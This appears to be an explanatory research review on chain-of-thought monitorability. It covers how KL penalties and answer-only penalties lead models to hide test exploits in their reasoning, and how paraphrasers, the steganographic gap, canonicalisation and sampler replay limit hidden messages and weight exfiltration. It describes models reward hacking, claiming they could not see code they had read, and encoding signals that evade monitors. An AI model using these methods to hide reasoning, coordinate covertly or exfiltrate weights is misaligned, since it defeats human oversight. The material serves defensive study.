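Golechha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can act as an unintended conflicting reward. The text with the lowest divergence looks like the reference model's usual reasoning, which almost never plans an exploit, while the reward for passing the tests favours the exploit. On this view, the conflict depends on the reference model. If that model openly discussed the flaws it found in tests, a KL penalty would help preserve that habit.

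The framework fits the cheating experiments only loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues mainly study tasks where the model needs its written reasoning. On those tasks, they found that models had more difficulty learning from conflicting rewards because their habit of reasoning openly was strong. The Olmo models could use the exploit without writing about it, which may be why such a weak penalty had such a large effect.

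That condition may be common in practice. Golechha and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on tasks with known exploits, and the models could almost always find the exploit without written reasoning. This shows only what the models can do, since safety training usually discourages them from cheating. Golechha and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's real training environments once contained the three exploits used in the tests.

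### Penalties on the answer alone

Training can change a model's reasoning even if no penalty applies to the reasoning directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) describes experiments on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. In the simplest experiment, the model worked out which objects would set off a detector, then gave an answer with a short explanation. Training deducted reward each time the word "detector" appeared in the explanation. In some runs, the word also disappeared completely from the chain of thought, where it wasn't penalized.

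In a second experiment, the model had to find the size of the largest "island" in a grid of numbers and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer so that honest work would always fail, and the model could succeed only by cheating, either by reading the answer in the checker's code or by changing the code. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's explanations, the phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning too, and the model succeeded as often as before.

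On its own, this is weak evidence that the model was concealing anything, because it usually just wrote "answer" instead. The researchers therefore replaced the word count with a language-model judge that penalised explanations that revealed the model was reading the checker's code. The judge never saw the chain of thought, but the chain of thought also came to mention the code less often. In most answers, the model claimed it couldn't see the code, even though it read the code in the same turn.

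The model succeeded less often with the judge's penalty (82.6%) than without it (93.8%). In one run four times as long, success recovered to 87% and the reasoning revealed even less, so the gap may shrink with more training.

The researchers call the effect "feedback spillover" and propose two causes. First, the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned in one can spread to the other. Second, the model reads its own reasoning before it answers. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to an innocent-looking answer, training on the answer's reward will reinforce both.

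In a test to separate the two causes, one copy of the model wrote the reasoning and another wrote the answer. This sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied widely between runs. Separate networks can't pass on a habit through shared weights, so the second cause probably contributes.

As with the Olmo models, the cheating required little or no written reasoning. Commenters also expected less spillover in a larger model, which might distinguish more sharply between its private reasoning and its public answer.

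Under the framework of Kaufmann and colleagues, these runs would not count as a conflict, because no part of the reward depended on the reasoning text. Spillover might also explain why half the mismatches remained when Golechha and colleagues applied the KL penalty only to the code. Pressure to write code in the reference model's style could have spread to the reasoning, but they didn't test this.

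### Who trains with a KL penalty

GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, includes a KL penalty in its standard form, but a later variant called DAPO removes it (*BFS-PO*, 2026). Golechha and colleagues used DAPO but added the penalty back.

Published practice in 2025 and 2026 varies. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open model, keeps the KL term but says that different subjects benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. DeepSeek also corrected the standard KL estimate, which can give an extremely large push to words that the policy writes much less often than the reference model does. With β at 0.02, the standard estimate gives a push of +1.98 to a word that the reference model would write 100 times as often as the policy, while no word can get a push below −0.02.

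Some smaller projects use a very small KL penalty or none. *Euston* (2026), which trains an eight-billion-parameter model to reject false mathematical claims, sets the coefficient at 0.001, a twentieth of the value in the cheating experiments. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets it at zero because the model has to learn behaviours that the reference model rarely shows, such as stopping its reasoning early. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training lacked the memory to also hold a reference model.

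On-policy distillation can also apply similar pressure. A student model writes text, and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of a teacher model. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses a version that compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Golechha and colleagues list this method as another possible implicit reward on the chain of thought. Whether it discourages the student from admitting an exploit would depend on how openly the teacher reasons.

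Early published work on training from human feedback included a KL penalty, but most closed developers do not say whether they use one now. A developer could truthfully say that no reward depends on its model's chain of thought while applying a KL penalty to every token of it. For this reason, Golechha and colleagues argue that companies that claim not to optimise the chain of thought should also disclose any implicit rewards that act on it.

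## Defences that reduce the room for hidden information

A KL penalty applies to each hidden bit, but training can still favour hiding information if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. Other defences limit how many hidden bits can reach the reader, however large the reward is. For example, a developer could rewrite every answer so that only two hidden bits get through.

Rewriting the text and penalising KL divergence can also work together. If a policy has to repeat one bit in ten choices between equally likely words so that the bit survives rewriting, its KL divergence rises by 6.9 nats instead of 0.69. The penalty applies to everything the policy writes, while the reward depends only on what remains after rewriting.

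### Measuring what survives a paraphrase

The most studied defence of this kind is a paraphraser, a separate model that rewrites text in other words. Roger and Greenblatt tested it in 2023 with a procedure of four steps:

1. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that hides the string.
2. The paraphraser rewrites the answer and tries to keep its meaning.
3. A decoder that knows the code tries to recover the string from the rewritten answer.
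4. A judge, GPT-4, scores the answer before and after rewriting by comparing it with a reference answer.

The last step is necessary because a paraphraser could remove every hidden bit by deleting the answer, and an encoder could hide a lot of information in nonsense.

The encoders were programs that could call language models, so they had help that a model hiding information by itself would lack, such as codes agreed in advance. In one code, the answer opened with the chatbot's supposed age, a number from 0 to 63. In another, made-up acronyms or names encoded 30 bits. Two more codes came from watermarking, which slightly shifts a model's token probabilities to mark its text.

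The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4 used for many of the encoders. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a weaker model because one that could read a hidden message might also preserve it. The most effective version was given both the question and the answer, and kept only what was relevant to the question.

To estimate how much information got through, they counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If the message has n bits and the decoder recovers it in a fraction f of cases, the capacity is

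C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1−f)·log₂((2^n − 1)/(1−f)).

The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains if all wrong messages are equally likely when decoding fails. For the age code, n is 6, so a decoder that recovered the age a quarter of the time would receive 0.71 bits per answer. A decoder that guessed at random would be right once in 64 times and receive no information. A 30-bit message recovered 5% of the time gives 1.2 bits. The formula counts partly correct messages as failures, so it can underestimate the capacity, but Roger and Greenblatt report that two other estimates gave similar results.

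Paraphrasing almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is about half a percent of the entropy in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to open-ended questions, which averaged 783 bits in 1,274 characters, or 615 bits per kilobyte.

The codes that worked through prompts hid at most 30 bits per answer, so the test behind that percentage never included an encoder that used most of the available entropy. It therefore doesn't show that the paraphraser would remove 99.5% of a full-capacity message. A reply under Roger and Greenblatt's companion post suggests that better codes might get much more than 3 bits per kilobyte through. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that rewording disrupted an established code between two agents, but agents who practised through the paraphraser regained most of their accuracy.

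### When a few bits are enough

Whether a low capacity is safe depends on what the hidden information is for. The companion post considers models that can read 100 kilobytes of text at once. At 2 bits per kilobyte, they could receive at most 200 hidden bits, too few to explain a complicated software vulnerability. But one bit might be enough to tell several models to begin a plan they already share, and Roger and Greenblatt's election-year code needs only 4.2 bits.

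Paraphrasing a finished answer limits the hidden information that reaches later readers, but it can't stop a model from using reasoning hidden in its own text, because the model processes each word as soon as it generates it. To limit that reasoning, a developer would have to divide the chain of thought into pieces and paraphrase each one before the model continued. Roger and Greenblatt think this would be difficult for pieces of only a few tokens.

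Paraphrasing lowered the measured quality of answers to open-ended questions by 8%, even when the answers contained no hidden message. The loss was very small on mathematics questions, where the paraphrased answers kept most of GPT-4's advantage over the paraphraser. At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added 5% to the cost of running the model and 50% to the delay.

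Rewriting only suspicious answers may save money, but it can miss most hidden messages. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested this on 104 answers that hid messages in their choice of synonyms. Rewriting every answer prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the answers flagged by a detector set to give few false alarms prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive detector gave better protection but also led to changes in 35 of 104 clean answers. Selective rewriting is even less promising against a perfectly secure code, because a detector that uses only the text can't tell which answers hide messages.

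### Messages in the meaning

Even a perfect paraphraser leaves codes based on meaning in place. If a user asks for an example of a mammal and the reference model is equally likely to name any of eight animals, the choice can carry three bits. A paraphraser can reword an answer about whales, but to replace the whale with a bat, it has to write a new answer. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a weaker model might suspect the choice but be unable to write an equally good answer about something else. In one of their examples, a user asks for a password, the encoder supplies the hidden message as the password, and the paraphraser copies it as it would any password.

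Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information encoded in the kind of reasoning step used survived rewording better than information encoded in particular words. However, a paraphraser that knew which kind of step to remove could erase much of the information encoded in the steps.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) directly compares six codes. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and to decide from a summary whether to approve the loan. In the artificial data, the correct decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summaries couldn't mention nationality, so the model learned to signal it indirectly. Decisions based only on the financial details could be about 70% accurate.

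One paraphraser made light changes. The other had instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the facts. The table shows how often the model decided correctly from the rewritten summaries. With the original summaries, it was always correct.

| How the summary signals nationality | Light paraphrase | Strong paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
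| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical risk memo | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The two codes in the last rows, which depend on meaning, survived both paraphrasers almost intact. This is consistent with Roger and Greenblatt's measurements, because even a code that works every time conveys only one bit per summary, which is below their figure of 2 bits per answer.

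The strong paraphraser did better against the other codes, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the light one. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. More thorough rewriting may therefore introduce more factual errors.

This also makes it harder to interpret the paraphrase test that Anthropic applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, according to Anwar and colleagues, later to Claude Opus 4.6. The test could miss codes that survive rewording. It could also give a false alarm if the paraphraser damaged the reasoning, making the model trained on the paraphrases less accurate. The loan experiment shows that both failures are possible, but its codes were planted, and codes that emerge in ordinary training might be less robust.

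### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a different test that doesn't require removing the code. It compares how useful the same text is to two models, a receiver and a sentinel. The receiver may know the code, and in tests of hidden reasoning it is the model that wrote the text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

An auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score it. For each reader, the usable information in a text Z is the improvement in the best average score the reader can achieve:

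I(Z) = (best score with Z) − (best score without Z).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ(Z) = I_receiver(Z) − I_sentinel(Z).

Suppose a chain of thought contains hidden hints for passing difficult software tests. The receiver and the sentinel each pass 40% of the tests without the chain of thought. When they can read it, the receiver passes 80% and the sentinel passes 45%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel gains 5, so the gap is 35 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.875, so the sentinel missed seven-eighths of the receiver's gain.

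The calculation doesn't use the text's probability, so the auditor doesn't need to know the cover distribution. This is useful for chains of thought because, as Anwar and colleagues argue, to collect innocent examples, the auditor would already have to know which texts contain hidden information. The test can also detect a perfectly secure code, provided the hidden information helps with the chosen task. It can reveal a code that the reference model already uses, as long as the sentinel doesn't share it.

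The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on how many bits it contains. A one-bit signal that a test has a flaw could produce a large gap if passing the test depends on knowing about the flaw.

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the measure works as expected. They gave a receiver ordinary reasoning and a sentinel the same reasoning with a varying share of the words encoded in rot13. When the receiver and sentinel were identical models, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all of them encoded.

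They then trained models to track coin flips using code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the four-word model was the receiver and a model trained without any code was the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. With the two-word model as the sentinel, the gap fell to 0.29. When the sentinel could reason for longer about the two-word code, it inferred the meanings more often and the gap shrank.

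In the loan experiment, the receiver's accuracy exceeded the sentinel's by 27 to 52 percentage points across the six codes, including the two that survived paraphrasing. In a separate loan experiment, a model learned to signal its decision through the tone of the summary. An untrained sentinel could read the tone as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap. The measure therefore does not detect a code that any capable reader can understand.

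Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to build a defence, training a small paraphraser to reduce it on the coin-flip texts without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel, whereas an ordinary paraphraser might have destroyed information. A developer who wants to monitor reasoning is better off translating a code into plain language than erasing it.

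The measure's main weakness is that the auditor has to choose the right task. In one test, rot13 disguised the words in a chain of thought but left the digits unchanged. The sentinel could still use the digits to answer mathematics questions, so the gap on that task was near zero and did not reveal the disguised text. The gap was large when the task was to find places where the model said it knew it was being tested.

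The sentinel also has to be a fair comparison. In the loan experiment, the heading-based code initially gave a 52-point gap, partly because the sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of the summaries. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it rewrote them in its own style before deciding. A receiver could also distort the result by deliberately doing badly on the audit. The auditor must be able to replay the texts to both models, and the test misses hidden information that becomes useful only after the audit ends. The test also requires running both models, with and without the text, on tasks with known answers.

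### Removing arbitrary choices

A developer can also remove the choices that could encode hidden information. If a program contains ten independent instructions that can run in any order, there are about 3.6 million possible orders, enough to carry 21.8 bits. If an automatic tool always puts the instructions in alphabetical order, their order carries no hidden information. Dimgba and Williams note a similar defence in computer networks, where a filter standardises the parts of data packets that senders could use for covert signals.

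Roger and Greenblatt suggest applying the idea to other kinds of text. A developer could require code to follow strict style rules, or penalise a model for giving an unusual example when a standard one exists, such as the first on the relevant Wikipedia page. A large enough reward could outweigh the penalty, whereas a tool that rewrites the text into a standard form removes the model's choice.

This defence would be most useful for tasks with many arbitrary choices, such as the packing problem. But the developer has to know which choices are arbitrary. Swapping two instructions in a program can change what it does, and Roger and Greenblatt warn that a weaker model may not understand the code well enough to tell when this happens. Standard examples also make answers less varied and sometimes less useful.

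Lowering the sampling temperature leaves fewer random choices for an outside program to exploit, but it doesn't stop a model that encodes a message itself, which doesn't need randomness. Even at a temperature of zero, the model can write one word when a hidden bit is 0 and another when it is 1.

### Replaying the sampler

An outside program that controls the sampler can hide messages without affecting the model's KL penalty. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against an attacker who takes over a server and uses this method to smuggle out the model's weights.

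A sampler's random numbers usually come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. If the operator fixes the seed in advance, a second, trusted server can work out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler writes A whenever its random number is below 0.6. If the seed gives 0.3, an honest server writes A. An encoder that writes B there to carry its message creates a mismatch, even if it writes A exactly 60% of the time overall. So a code that is perfectly secure against a warden who sees only the text can fail against one who also knows the seed.

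Honest servers also produce mismatches, because small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports mismatches on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens across four models. The checker has to tolerate some of these, which leaves an attacker a little room to hide information. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report that their method limits an attacker to less than 0.5% of the information that could otherwise leak. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

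The method requires a trusted second server and a seed that the attacker can't choose. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that a receiver can recover the seed from the text, so a sender who chooses the seed can use it as the message without causing any mismatch. The extra computation is modest because a server can check a finished text several times faster than it can generate one.

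Replaying the sampler doesn't detect a message that the model itself hides. The trusted server runs the same model on the same prompt, so the hidden value changes the probabilities identically on both servers and the tokens match. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme does not cover a model that leaks its weights as part of its intended behaviour. A KL penalty does apply to the model, but not to an outside sampler.

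Monitoring can also miss leaks of small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the seed and departs from the token it selects only at near-ties, where mismatches are common even without an attack. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their monitor failed to detect a leak of 0.03 bits per token within 250 responses. At that rate, stealing a model would be very slow, but a 128-bit encryption key would fit in about 4,200 tokens.
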